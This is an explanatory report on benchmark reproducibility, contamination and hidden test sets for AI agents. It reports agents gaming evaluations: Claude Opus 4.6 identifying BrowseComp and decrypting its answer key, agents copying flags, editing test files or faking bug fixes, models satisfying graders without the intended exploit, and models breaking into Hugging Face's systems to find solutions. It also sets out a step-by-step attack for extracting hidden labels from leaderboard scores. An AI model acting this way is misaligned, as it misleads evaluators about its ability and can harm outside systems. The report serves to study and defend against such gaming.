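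The audit covers papers that introduced benchmarks, several of them years old. *Evaluation Cards* examines reported scores, which are closer to what most readers see. Its database holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, collected from leaderboards, evaluation programs and direct contributions. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lack at least one of the basic settings needed for a rerun. The maximum output length is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every record for an agent benchmark lacks both the evaluation plan and the limits.

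The standard for passing was low, since the basic settings do not include seeds or hardware. But a setting missing from the database may still be public elsewhere. Epoch AI, for example, publishes its token limits for SWE-bench Verified, so a gap of 100% probably reflects how results get into the database as much as what evaluators disclose. A reader who wants to rerun a particular result can check the original report for missing settings.

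Batzner and colleagues report higher rates for their collection, which *Evaluation Cards* also draws on. Across 31 sources and formats, an average of 23% of records include the temperature. Such averages depend heavily on the weighting. For example, 27% of records name the service or platform that ran the model if every format counts equally, but only 2% do if every record counts equally. Evidently, a few large sources almost always omit it.

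Model developers publish the fewest settings. The database behind *Evaluation Cards* had one result from the developer and another from an outside evaluator for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. The developer's record is the only one for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, but only 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

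Developers' own announcements can be more informative than these records. For example, OpenAI's footnote about GPT-5 lets outsiders reconstruct the list of SWE-bench Verified tasks it used. They would also need to know when to stop the agent, but most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token budget.

Missing settings matter most when two scores disagree, as they often do. *Evaluation Cards* found 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than its 5% threshold. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because the threshold takes no account of the number of tasks or runs, but readers can't tell which ones without the settings.

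### Cost, confidentiality and validity

The most common reason evaluators publish so little is probably the effort it takes. *Evaluation Cards* notes that earlier checklists made people enter the same information several times, and that few adopted them. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi think the harness should write the manifest automatically. They found many omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers, which suggests to them that authors mostly leave details out because nothing prompts them to record them.

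Cost is a weak reason for withholding records that are saved automatically, because most of the expense is in running the evaluation. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra expense of agent evaluations. Saving the settings of a run costs almost nothing extra. Preparing code that strangers can use does take work, so a small team may reasonably decide to publish its settings and rollouts first.

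Some evaluators cannot publish everything, because the system prompt is a trade secret, the tasks are a held-out set, or the tasks could help someone build a weapon. An evaluator with a secret system prompt can still publish a hash of it. If two evaluators' hashes match, readers know that the prompts were identical, although they cannot rerun either test. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold tasks and prompts, but it does not explain why the temperature and the output limit are missing from more than nine in ten results, since neither reveals anything about the test.

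A more serious objection is that an evaluator can disclose everything and still be wrong. SWE-Lancer had public tasks, a public harness and a private test set, but an agent could get a perfect score by replacing the tests. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept this objection and say their marks measure disclosure, not quality. Their scale would give a careless evaluator with a good logging program a higher mark than a careful one who writes little down.

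Zhu and colleagues could find the flaw in SWE-Lancer because they had its code. They also helped to fix CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. One of its attacks involves making a database pause. The grader only looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere, whether or not it ran. This had inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Readers who had only the scores would have thought the agents were much better at hacking than they were.

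### Packaging evaluations for AI agents to rerun

Lin (2026) argues in *Reproducibility in the Era of AI Agents* that lack of patience is becoming less of an obstacle to running published code, because people now give the job to an AI agent (separate from the one being tested). Researchers who saw a long list of installation steps used to decide that the result was not worth the trouble. An agent will work through them all, correcting file paths and installing missing software. Lin concludes that authors should package their materials for agents first.

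Lin, who works on search engines, has been doing this with a research toolkit called Anserini. Many authors supply one large script meant to reproduce everything, which Lin considers fragile. Anserini instead has small tools that each do one job and can describe their own options. Short instructions tell the agent how to combine them, what result to expect and what to do about common errors. Further details are in separate files, because an agent performs worse when it has to read too much at once.

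If a student asks for a standard result on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries, the agent has to work out that the student probably means a particular subset of 6,980 queries. It then has to find the matching index, run the search, compute the score and compare it with the reference. A newcomer could easily choose the full set of queries by mistake, because its name is almost the same.

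Lin acknowledges that agents run out of budget, invent fixes that do not work, and have trouble knowing when to stop. Lin also expects some of this advice to be out of date within months.

Delegating reproduction to an agent should work particularly well for recomputing scores from saved rollouts, which is cheap and has one right answer. An agent has already done this for the legal benchmark in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*. Rerunning an agent evaluation is harder to delegate because each attempt costs money and the result varies by chance. The instructions would have to include an expected range and the number of runs used to calculate it.

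Letting the agent see the published score is also risky. An agent that knows the target and can repair whatever seems broken could keep changing package versions or time limits until the numbers match, then report success. The legal study avoided this by withholding the published numbers from its agent. Evaluators who package a test for agents could do the same, and ask for a list of every change the agent made to get the code to run.

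## How published test material raises scores without raising ability

Once test material is public, an agent's score can rise in four ways that have little to do with its ability. The developer can train the model on the tasks or tune the scaffold to them. The agent can find the answers during the test, and either the developer or the agent can exploit a weakness in the grader.

Each of these depends on different files, so an evaluator who is worried about one of them rarely has to withhold everything.

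| How the score rises | Published material that makes it possible | Material that matters little |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the tasks | Tasks with their answers, including rollouts of successful attempts | Time limits, container hashes, software versions |
| Finding answers during the test | Answers or worked solutions anywhere the agent can reach | Grader code that contains no answers |
| Tuning a scaffold | Task descriptions and a way to score attempts | Worked solutions |
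| Exploiting a grader | The code of the grader and the harness | Worked solutions |

If a task generator and its seed are both public, anyone can produce the tasks, and often the answers as well. Publishing a seed that controls only the model's choice of words does not reveal the tasks or the answers.

### Training on the tasks

Developers sometimes deliberately train on public test material. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to state that it had trained on a mixture of the public training and test puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning, not only the training puzzles. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

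Test questions can also get into training data by accident when developers collect text from the web. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model warns that contamination may have inflated the result. Developers try to remove test questions before training, but the usual filters look for matching strings of words and miss reworded questions. In one experiment, a model with 13 billion parameters reached GPT-4's level on a test after training on reworded versions of the test's questions.

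*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites that experiment and sorts contamination by the safeguard it defeats. Each type in the table gets past the usual safeguard against the type above it.

| Type | What reaches the model | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, even if reworded or translated | Keep the item private |
| Derivative | The source from which the item's author wrote it, such as a published case report | Control the sources, or write items that combine several |
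| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Ask about outcomes still unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | Many other items with the same pattern | Change names and numbers, and compare the scores |
| Acquired | The answer itself, during the test | Isolate the agent and review its rollouts |

Keeping a test set private therefore prevents only direct contamination. Suppose an evaluator secretly picks 100 old bugs from public Python projects. Nobody can train on the list, but the fixes are in the projects' public histories, and a model may have learned them there.

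Angulo and colleagues also had two outside coders check which of five types of contamination were addressed in each of 41 documents, including developers' reports and evaluation papers. No document addressed all five. The counts for individual types are less certain, because the coders often disagreed. Their median agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about when a type applied, so evaluators who use this classification will probably need clearer rules.

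### Finding answers during the test

An agent with web access can look up answers that were never in its training data. The makers of a benchmark cannot rule this out in advance, because it depends on what the agent could reach in a given run. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report on this risk with each score.

Public tasks are easy to find with a web search. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, ran 40 web searches about 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In 35 searches, the first ten results included a page linked to the task. Seven searches led directly to the solution and another 23 to part of it. No agent was taking the test, so these results show only how often an agent would have had the opportunity to find such material.

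In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, on six sets of medical questions and looked for three kinds of leak. The mildest was a search result from a site that hosts benchmarks or exam questions. The next was a page with the question's wording but not its answer, and the most serious was a page with both.

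Only pages that contained the answer clearly helped the agent. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the agent's current answer was correct in 8% of cases just before it opened such a page and in 90% just after. The agent often gave worse answers after finding search results that merely pointed to a benchmark, perhaps because it was already struggling by then.

Leaks were common but had little effect on the overall score. On MedMCQA, an older question set that many websites have copied, the agent opened a page with the answer for about 24% of the questions. It scored 87% overall, and would have scored about 85% with those questions excluded. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but scored only two points higher with web search than without it (99% against 97%). It either knew enough to answer most of the questions or had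 learned the answers in training.

Wang and colleagues put the largest score inflation at 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8%) and its score on those for which it met no trace of a benchmark (20.8%). But the questions with no trace may differ in difficulty from the rest. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, so counting those three as wrong would lower its score by two points.

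The effect can be much larger when the agent would otherwise fail. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added web search to an agent that solves capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the solver must find a secret text called a flag. On NYU CTF Bench, a collection of past competition challenges, the agent's success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or 62 more solutions across three models and 180 challenges. In the logs, the researchers found 63 cases in which the agent had copied a flag from an outside source and eight in which it had followed a published solution, enough to explain the whole gain. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag.

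People in these competitions search the web too, so turning search off would also exclude a legitimate skill from the test. An evaluator can block known sources of answers instead, but no blocklist is complete. Anthropic published the list it used for Humanity's Last Exam and later found three more cases of cheating that its original detection had missed.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp's answers

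BrowseComp, the set of 1,266 hard web research questions described earlier, encrypts its answers, but its public code contains the password. Anthropic tested a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents on the benchmark and, after improving its methods for detecting cheating, found that the team had answered 11 of the questions from benchmark material. Nine of those answers had leaked onto the web. For the other two questions, the model identified the test and decrypted the answers itself.

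The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how this happened. The model first searched normally, in one case using about 30 million tokens and covering sources in twelve languages. After hundreds of searches had failed, it noted in its written reasoning that the question was oddly specific and might come from a benchmark. It went through the benchmarks it knew of, found BrowseComp's code, which included the password, and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool could not read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face.

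In one of the two cases, the model confirmed the decrypted answer with a normal search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer directly. Another 16 runs tried the same approach but failed for technical reasons, such as a page that required a login. In four cases, the model searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply, so this behaviour can also lower an agent's score. Anthropic does not consider it an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to avoid such material.

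The team of agents used benchmark material on 0.87% of the problems (11 of 1,266) and the single agent on 0.24% (3). The Decoder reports these as the rates of decryption attempts, but Anthropic's counts show that they cover every answer taken from benchmark material. A team presumably searches more, so it has more chances to find a leak. But there were only 14 cases, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time.

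Anthropic corrected the two scores differently. For the single agent, it marked the three answers as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the team, it blocked the leaked pages and reran the 11 problems. The team solved eight of them without those pages, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the score would have been 85.94%. A rerun gives a better estimate of ability, but because only the team had one, the two corrected scores are not quite comparable.

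### What canary strings and encryption can do

A canary string is a unique text, usually a long series of random characters, that an evaluator places in every test file. Developers can search their training data for it and delete the files that contain it. Outsiders can check whether a model can recite the string. If it can, its training data probably included some text containing the string.

Filtering works only if developers do it, and only on copies that still include the canary string. Someone who translates a task or pastes it into a forum post will usually leave the string out. The recital test is weak evidence because a model may have learned the tasks without memorising the string, or may know the string from an article about canaries. Yang and colleagues point out that such signals alone do not show how benchmark information became available.

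A canary string also does not stop an agent from opening the file during the test. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, propose a second use that might detect this. An evaluator would hide random values where an honest agent has no reason to look, such as next to the answer key, and distrust the score of any run in which one appears. An agent that reads the key without repeating the value would still go undetected unless the evaluator also recorded which files it opened.

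Encrypting test material with a published password protects against accidental exposure. A search engine can't match a question to encrypted text, and a model learns nothing useful from training on encrypted text. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's rollouts are encrypted this way too. Outsiders can still decrypt the files, which they need to do to run the test or check the results.

Encrypting the answers used to protect them better, because a person had to decide to decrypt them. Now an agent can do it during a test. Once anyone posts the decrypted text, search engines can find it and developers may collect it for training. Keeping the password secret would prevent this, but outsiders would then have to ask for it. Wang and colleagues recommend a compromise, which is to require a login for the download. A login would not stop a determined person, but similar obstacles blocked some of Claude's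 attempts on BrowseComp.

### Tuning a scaffold to known tasks

A developer can also build knowledge of a test into the code around the model, either openly, as with the WebArena agent that had hand-written procedures for particular websites, or by mistake. Yang and colleagues examined nine configurations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and confirmed that test material had entered the scaffold or evaluation code in four. One was the tau-bench scaffold whose worked examples came from the test. The others were for AssistantBench (web tasks), SciCode (scientific programming) and an older version of USACO (competitive programming).

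Withholding the solutions doesn't prevent this kind of tuning. A developer who has the tasks and a grader can try 20 prompts and keep the one with the best score, without reading any solutions. Some of the improvement may carry over to other tasks, but some will come from luck or from quirks of these particular tasks.

A general change to the prompt can raise a score only slightly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.84% on SWE-bench Verified with its standard prompt and 81.4% with one that told it to use its tools more than 100 times, write tests first and look for the root cause. These instructions are ordinary programming advice and contain nothing about specific tasks. One reason to publish the scaffold is that readers need to see the prompt to distinguish advice like this from hints about the test.

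Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark by training it on the benchmark's format and environment rather than its tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that a model trained on the typical structure of hacking challenges would score higher even on challenges it had never seen, but they have not tested this.

### Exploiting a known grader

Angulo and colleagues leave grader gaming out of their classification because it gives the agent no information about the answer. It changes what the grader does with the agent's work. It also needs a different remedy, since even perfect isolation from the web doesn't stop a grader from accepting bad work.

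Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that got perfect or near-perfect scores on most of eight well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks, as Buntz reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026). The scores show what deliberate cheating can achieve, and are not evidence that the agents on those leaderboards cheated.

Publishing the grader's code makes its weaknesses easier to find, but an agent can discover them without the code. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench that includes private tasks. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, still passed some of its 15 tasks without exploiting the software vulnerability being tested. They found another way to produce the effect on the server that the grader checked for.

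### How often agents cheat

CAISI found these cases by reviewing its own saved rollouts, and published the review in late 2025. A language model searched the logs for suspicious behaviour, and people confirmed each successful case.

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking challenges) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Read a later version of the code that contained the fix | o3: 2 |
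| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Passed the tests with code that would not really fix the bug | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Satisfied the grader without using the intended vulnerability | Five models, on several tasks |

CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the two cases raised o3's score by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the five cases raised o4-mini's by 1.0. Ordinary variation between runs can be larger. The effect on Cybench scores is harder to calculate because the number of attempts per task varied between models.

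Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench challenge, but none guessed correctly. Several models edited the test files in SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the harness restored the files before grading. The rate of successful cheating was therefore low partly because of safeguards like this one, and it might be higher on a benchmark with a weaker harness.

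CAISI acknowledges that its search tool may have missed some cases. The logs it reviewed are also from 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to how far newer models will go to find solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions.

More recent agent runs suggest that recalling answers from memory is also uncommon, at least in hacking tests. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts at 240 public challenges by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The agents recovered 1,056 flags, and in 62% to 87% of those recoveries, depending on the benchmark, the record included a working attack before the flag appeared.

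Most of the remaining recoveries do not seem to have come from memory. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning. Human reviewers checked each case and judged that the model had worked out 115 of the flags and recalled nine. One had leaked from the run's own context, one was a guess and one was unclear. In other cases, the flag appeared in a tool's output with no sign of an attack, so the challenge may have left it exposed. More than nine solutions could have been remembered, because an agent that carries out an attack from memory looks the same as one that worked it out.

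### Comparing old tasks with new ones

Researchers can also estimate the effect of publication by comparing public tasks with similar tasks whose solutions are not public. Lee and colleagues tested agents in five live hacking competitions in 2025, when no solutions to the challenges existed yet. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges in NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% of the live ones.

That is less than half the success rate, but the live challenges may have been harder. The old ones came from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, and organisers may have raised the difficulty since then. Matching old and live challenges by the share of human teams that solved them would make the comparison fairer.

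Lee and colleagues also told two of the models to rely on their own reasoning and not use knowledge of the assignment from their training. The two models' combined success rate on the old challenges fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. The researchers attribute much of this drop to the models no longer using remembered solutions. But the instruction could have discouraged the models from using ordinary knowledge of hacking, and a difference of 14 solutions in 360 could be chance.

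Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AICrypto*, found the opposite pattern in 150 cryptography challenges, of which 85 had official solutions online and 65 did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of the challenges with public solutions and 68% of those without, and o3 at its high setting solved 47% and 63%. By the published counts, all 17 models did worse on the challenges with public solutions.

Public solutions can hardly make a challenge harder, so the two groups must have differed in difficulty. Perhaps organisers are more likely to write up the hard ones. The difference in difficulty could hide a real benefit from contamination, just as one could exaggerate the benefit in Lee and colleagues' results. Also, 102 of the 150 challenges date from 2024 or 2025, so some solutions may have appeared too late to be in the models' training data. The result is good evidence against a very large effect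 on these models, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

Yang and colleagues controlled for difficulty more carefully. They paired tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had abandoned partly because of contamination, with similar non-benchmark bug fixes from the same projects. They dropped pairs in which either bug report revealed which file the fix had changed, which left 100 pairs. The models had no tools and had to name up to three files that the fix had changed. GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the non-benchmark ones.

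The 95% interval for that ten-point gap runs from −3 to +23 points, so the true effect could be zero or very large. The comparison bugs were public too, and GPT-4.1 may have learned both kinds in training. That would make the gap smaller than the full effect of contamination.

### Finding and closing loopholes

Public code also lets outsiders find weaknesses, as Zhu and colleagues did in SWE-Lancer. Lee and colleagues found faults, such as missing container files, in 26 of the 210 challenges in NYU CTF Bench, and repaired those they could. Organisations with closed tests can benefit too. CAISI plans to adopt the repairs to the public CVE-Bench for its private version.

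Reporting a flaw does not guarantee that it will be fixed, however. Anthropic described loopholes in the airline policy of tau2-bench when it released Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark's makers had still not fixed them when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so Anthropic left the airline tasks out of its results. Until the makers release a fix, everyone who uses the published benchmark gets the loopholes too, and a developer who does not account for them can report a higher score than one who does.

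Evaluators can look for loopholes before they publish anything. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest giving an agent a budget, for example 10,000 dollars, and telling it to cheat. If it fails, and solving the tasks honestly costs less than that budget, cheating is probably not the easier way to a high score. The evaluator would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, since newer agents may find loopholes that earlier ones missed.

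## Held-out task sets: who keeps them and how they wear out

An organiser who wants to keep test material from developers usually splits it into a public sample and a hidden set. The public sample shows developers what the tasks look like and lets them check that their agents run in the harness. The organiser runs or grades every submission on the hidden set to produce the scores. Developers can't train on the hidden tasks, but everyone else has to trust the organiser much more than if the tasks were public.

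### Three ways to hide a test

The contest website Kaggle hides only the answers to its test items. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses its Photo Quality Prediction contest, in which 200 teams could download all 12,000 test items without the correct labels and submitted lists of predicted labels. Kaggle scored submissions on 3,600 of the items for a public leaderboard and used the other 8,400 for the final ranking. A team that did well on the public leaderboard through luck had no advantage in the final ranking.

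Hiding only the answers is not enough for most agent tasks, because the answers are often online. Kio (2024) therefore hides the tasks too in *SWE-bench-secret*, a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo. The set has 457 bug-fixing tasks from three popular open-source projects, in the same format as SWE-bench. A researcher submits a settings file that names the agent's container image and start command. Kio's service runs the agent, grades its patches, replaces the project names in the logs and returns the logs with a report.

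Kio tested two agents on 58 of the tasks, both with GPT-4o. SWE-agent solved one (1.7%) and AutoCodeRover two (3.4%), compared with 18.3% and 19.0% on public tasks. Kio suggests that exposure to the public tasks in training may explain the drop, but the results by year are evidence against this. All three successes were on tasks from 2024, which were probably too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data. The comparison by year is weak too, since 27 of the 29 recent tasks came from one project and none of the 29 older ones did. The hidden tasks may be harder than the public ones, or some of them may be broken, but only Kio can check.

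But these bugs have public fixes, like other old bugs from public projects. The thesis gives each project's approximate number of commits and contributors, and Kio does not claim that researchers could never identify the projects.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients change with the name on the file. It publishes more, with 48 public profiles and 36 private ones. Anyone can submit saved decisions on the public profiles. If the maintainers have access to the model, they run it on the private profiles and mark the score as verified. If not, they recompute the score from the saved decisions and label it "trace-only". A score with neither check counts as self-reported, as does every score on the leaderboard so far, including the authors' own.

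Morla and colleagues also publish a hash of each private profile. Once someone produces a profile, others can use its hash to check that it hasn't changed, but they can't tell from the hash alone whether the profile describes a nurse or a pilot. The paper's claim that a third party can use the hashes to confirm the composition of the private set without seeing an item therefore goes too far.

| | Kaggle's photo contest | SWE-bench-secret | AgentFairBench |
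|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders see | All test items, without answers | The number of tasks and rough details of the projects | The public profiles, the rules for writing profiles, and hashes of the private ones |
| What the developer submits | Predictions | The agent in a container | Saved decisions and details of the model |
| What outsiders can check | That the items are sensible | How an agent behaved, if its developer shares the logs | Scores on the public profiles |
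| What they must trust | The answers and the scoring | The tasks, the runs and the grading | The private profiles and any verified score |

### How scores give away the answers

Even if nobody sees the answers, each score reveals a little about them. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that uses nothing else. Suppose a contest has yes-or-no answers, and 4,000 of them count towards the public leaderboard. The attacker then:

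1. submits many lists of random answers,
2. notes the score of each list,
3. keeps the lists that scored at least 50%,
4. submits a final list with the answer that most of the kept lists gave for each item.

Random lists score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so the kept lists average about 50.6%. The advantage δ of 0.6 points is tiny, but a majority vote accumulates it. With m kept lists, the final list is right on a share of items of about:

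$$\Phi\left(2\delta\sqrt{m}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the attacker submits 1,000 random lists and keeps 500, the final list scores about 61%. The attacker knows nothing about the subject, and the same list would score about 50% on the items that don't count towards the leaderboard.

Kaggle limited how often teams could submit and rounded the scores to five decimal places. Limiting submissions helps, but the rounding hides almost nothing, because the scores of random lists differ by far more than 0.00001.

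Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard called the Ladder, which changes a team's score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Suppose the best score is 60% and the margin is two points. The team's next three submissions score 61.5%, 59% and 61.9%, and the leaderboard shows 60% each time. A fourth scores 62.6%, which clears the margin, so the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and shows 62%. An attacker learns almost nothing from the first three submissions, because the leaderboard shows the same score after each.

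The paper defines a leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the score on display and the true score of the best submission so far. For k submissions and n test items, it proves these bounds, apart from constant factors:

$$\text{ordinary leaderboard under attack: at least } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{Ladder: at most } \left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

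With 4,000 items, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by ten but raises the second by only 11%. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, so a better method than the Ladder may exist.

The guarantee is weak for task sets as small as most agent evaluations use. For 457 tasks and 100 submissions, the Ladder's error bound is about 29 percentage points if the constant factor is 1. Actual errors should be far smaller, because the bound covers the worst possible sequence of submissions.

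The margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically. It accepts a submission that improves on the previous best by more than one standard error of the paired difference. They tested it against the attack with 4,000 scored labels and 8,000 others. The ordinary leaderboard showed a large false improvement, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance for that many random lists.

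They then reran the photo contest's 1,785 valid submissions through the Ladder. The rankings hardly changed, and the few differences in the top ten were not statistically significant. This contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm to such a contest, but not that it would protect one with a lot of overfitting.

A team can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed to keep the error below a given level grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. An organiser who suspects that one team has ten accounts would need about ten times as many tasks.

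The attack does not carry over directly to agents, since a random patch almost never fixes a bug, but the amount of information in each reply still matters. A total score on 457 tasks has 458 possible values, so it gives less information than nine yes-or-no answers. A list of which tasks passed can give as much as 457 such answers. The keeper of a hidden set could therefore publish these lists for released agents but return only the total after a private trial.

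### The best of many tries

A developer can also inflate its score on a hidden set without attacking it, by testing many versions of an agent and publishing only the best result. If run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will be 2.3 points too high on average, because the highest of ten normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Chatbot Arena of letting large companies do this. Visitors to the site ask a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a scale like that of chess ratings. The Arena has no fixed set of tasks, but companies can test unreleased models there in private. Many of the authors work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

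To find the private models, the researchers collected about 5,900 matchups between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had trained it. They identified 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. The Arena published scores only for models that the companies released.

Singh and colleagues then submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

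The organisers of the leaderboard, now called Arena, replied that their rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could do such testing, subject to capacity. They also said that the difference between the two copies was noise, because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but it does not answer the complaint, because a developer can exploit noise by publishing the better of two results.

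The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. The paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in a summary but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text and appendix. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, objects that the paper's simulation mixes two effects. A developer who tests 50 different versions may find one that really is better, which a benchmark is supposed to help with, so only the part of the gain that comes from luck is an error.

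It is possible to separate the two effects. Let σ_t be the standard deviation of the versions' true scores, σ_n the standard deviation of the noise, and m the average distance of the highest of N normal draws above the mean (1.54 for ten draws and 2.25 for 50). Then:

$$\text{total gain} = m\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_n^2} \qquad\qquad \text{part due to luck} = \frac{m\,\sigma_n^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_n^2}}$$

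Singh and colleagues calculate that 3,000 votes leave noise of 6.3 points, and they use a true spread of 20 points as an example. The table applies the formulas to those values and to an agent with the usual noise of 1.5 points and an assumed true spread of one point.

| | True spread | Noise | Total gain | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, best of 50 identical versions | 0 | 6.3 | 14 | 14 |
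| Chatbot Arena, best of 50 different versions | 20 | 6.3 | 47 | 4 |
| Agent evaluation, best of 10 identical versions | 0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Agent evaluation, best of 10 different versions | 1 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

For identical versions, the paper's appendix gives 17.7 points because its approximation is too high for 50 draws. The correct figure is 14, which is close to Arena's 11. Arena is therefore right that luck adds little to a score based on thousands of votes, at least if the versions differ as much as in the paper's example. But a company that could test only one version would still miss a large real gain. In the agent evaluation, luck accounts for about two thirds of the gain, so private trials distort those scores more.

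Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes remove the luck involved in choosing the best of several scores. Arena did not adopt the paper's main recommendation, to permanently publish the score of every private version. The blogger Simon Willison criticised Arena's first response for skipping over the practice of choosing the best score and quietly withdrawing the rest. Arena's leaderboard policy, updated in September 2025 when it was called LMArena, still limits the leaderboard to generally available models but adds a public log of changes to the scoring method.

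Running a chosen agent again on the same hidden tasks corrects for a lucky first run, but the developer may also have chosen a version that happens to suit those tasks, which a rerun would not reveal. The second hidden part of Kaggle's test data addresses both problems, provided the organiser uses it only once per contest.

### Who else sees the tasks

Hidden tasks often leave the organiser's machines during the test. Both agents in Kio's experiment used GPT-4o, which runs on a company's servers, so the text of the hidden tasks went there. The makers of the ARC-AGI visual puzzles test commercial models on a "semi-private" set, because the companies receive the puzzles. They keep a fully private set for contest entries that run without internet access.

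Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the questions visitors asked on Chatbot Arena. They also trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. When that data's share of the training mixture rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the same gain might not appear in people's votes. The result is still a warning for anyone with a fixed hidden set, which is closer to ArenaHard than to live voting.

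The organiser may also have given somebody access to the tasks. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on it. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that OpenAI had not seen a separate part of the benchmark.

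A developer who knows the held-out problems and has promised not to train on them can still collect training material on the same topics, or choose the version of a model that does best on the problems. An outsider could not detect either from the score.

The unseen part allows a partial check. If a company's model does much better on the problems the company could see than on the rest, access probably helped. But suppose the two parts have 250 and 50 problems of equal difficulty and the model solves about 60%. The difference between its two scores then has a standard error of 7.6 points, so a gap would have to be at least about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. A smaller benefit could change a ranking without being detected.

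### Testing in sealed hardware

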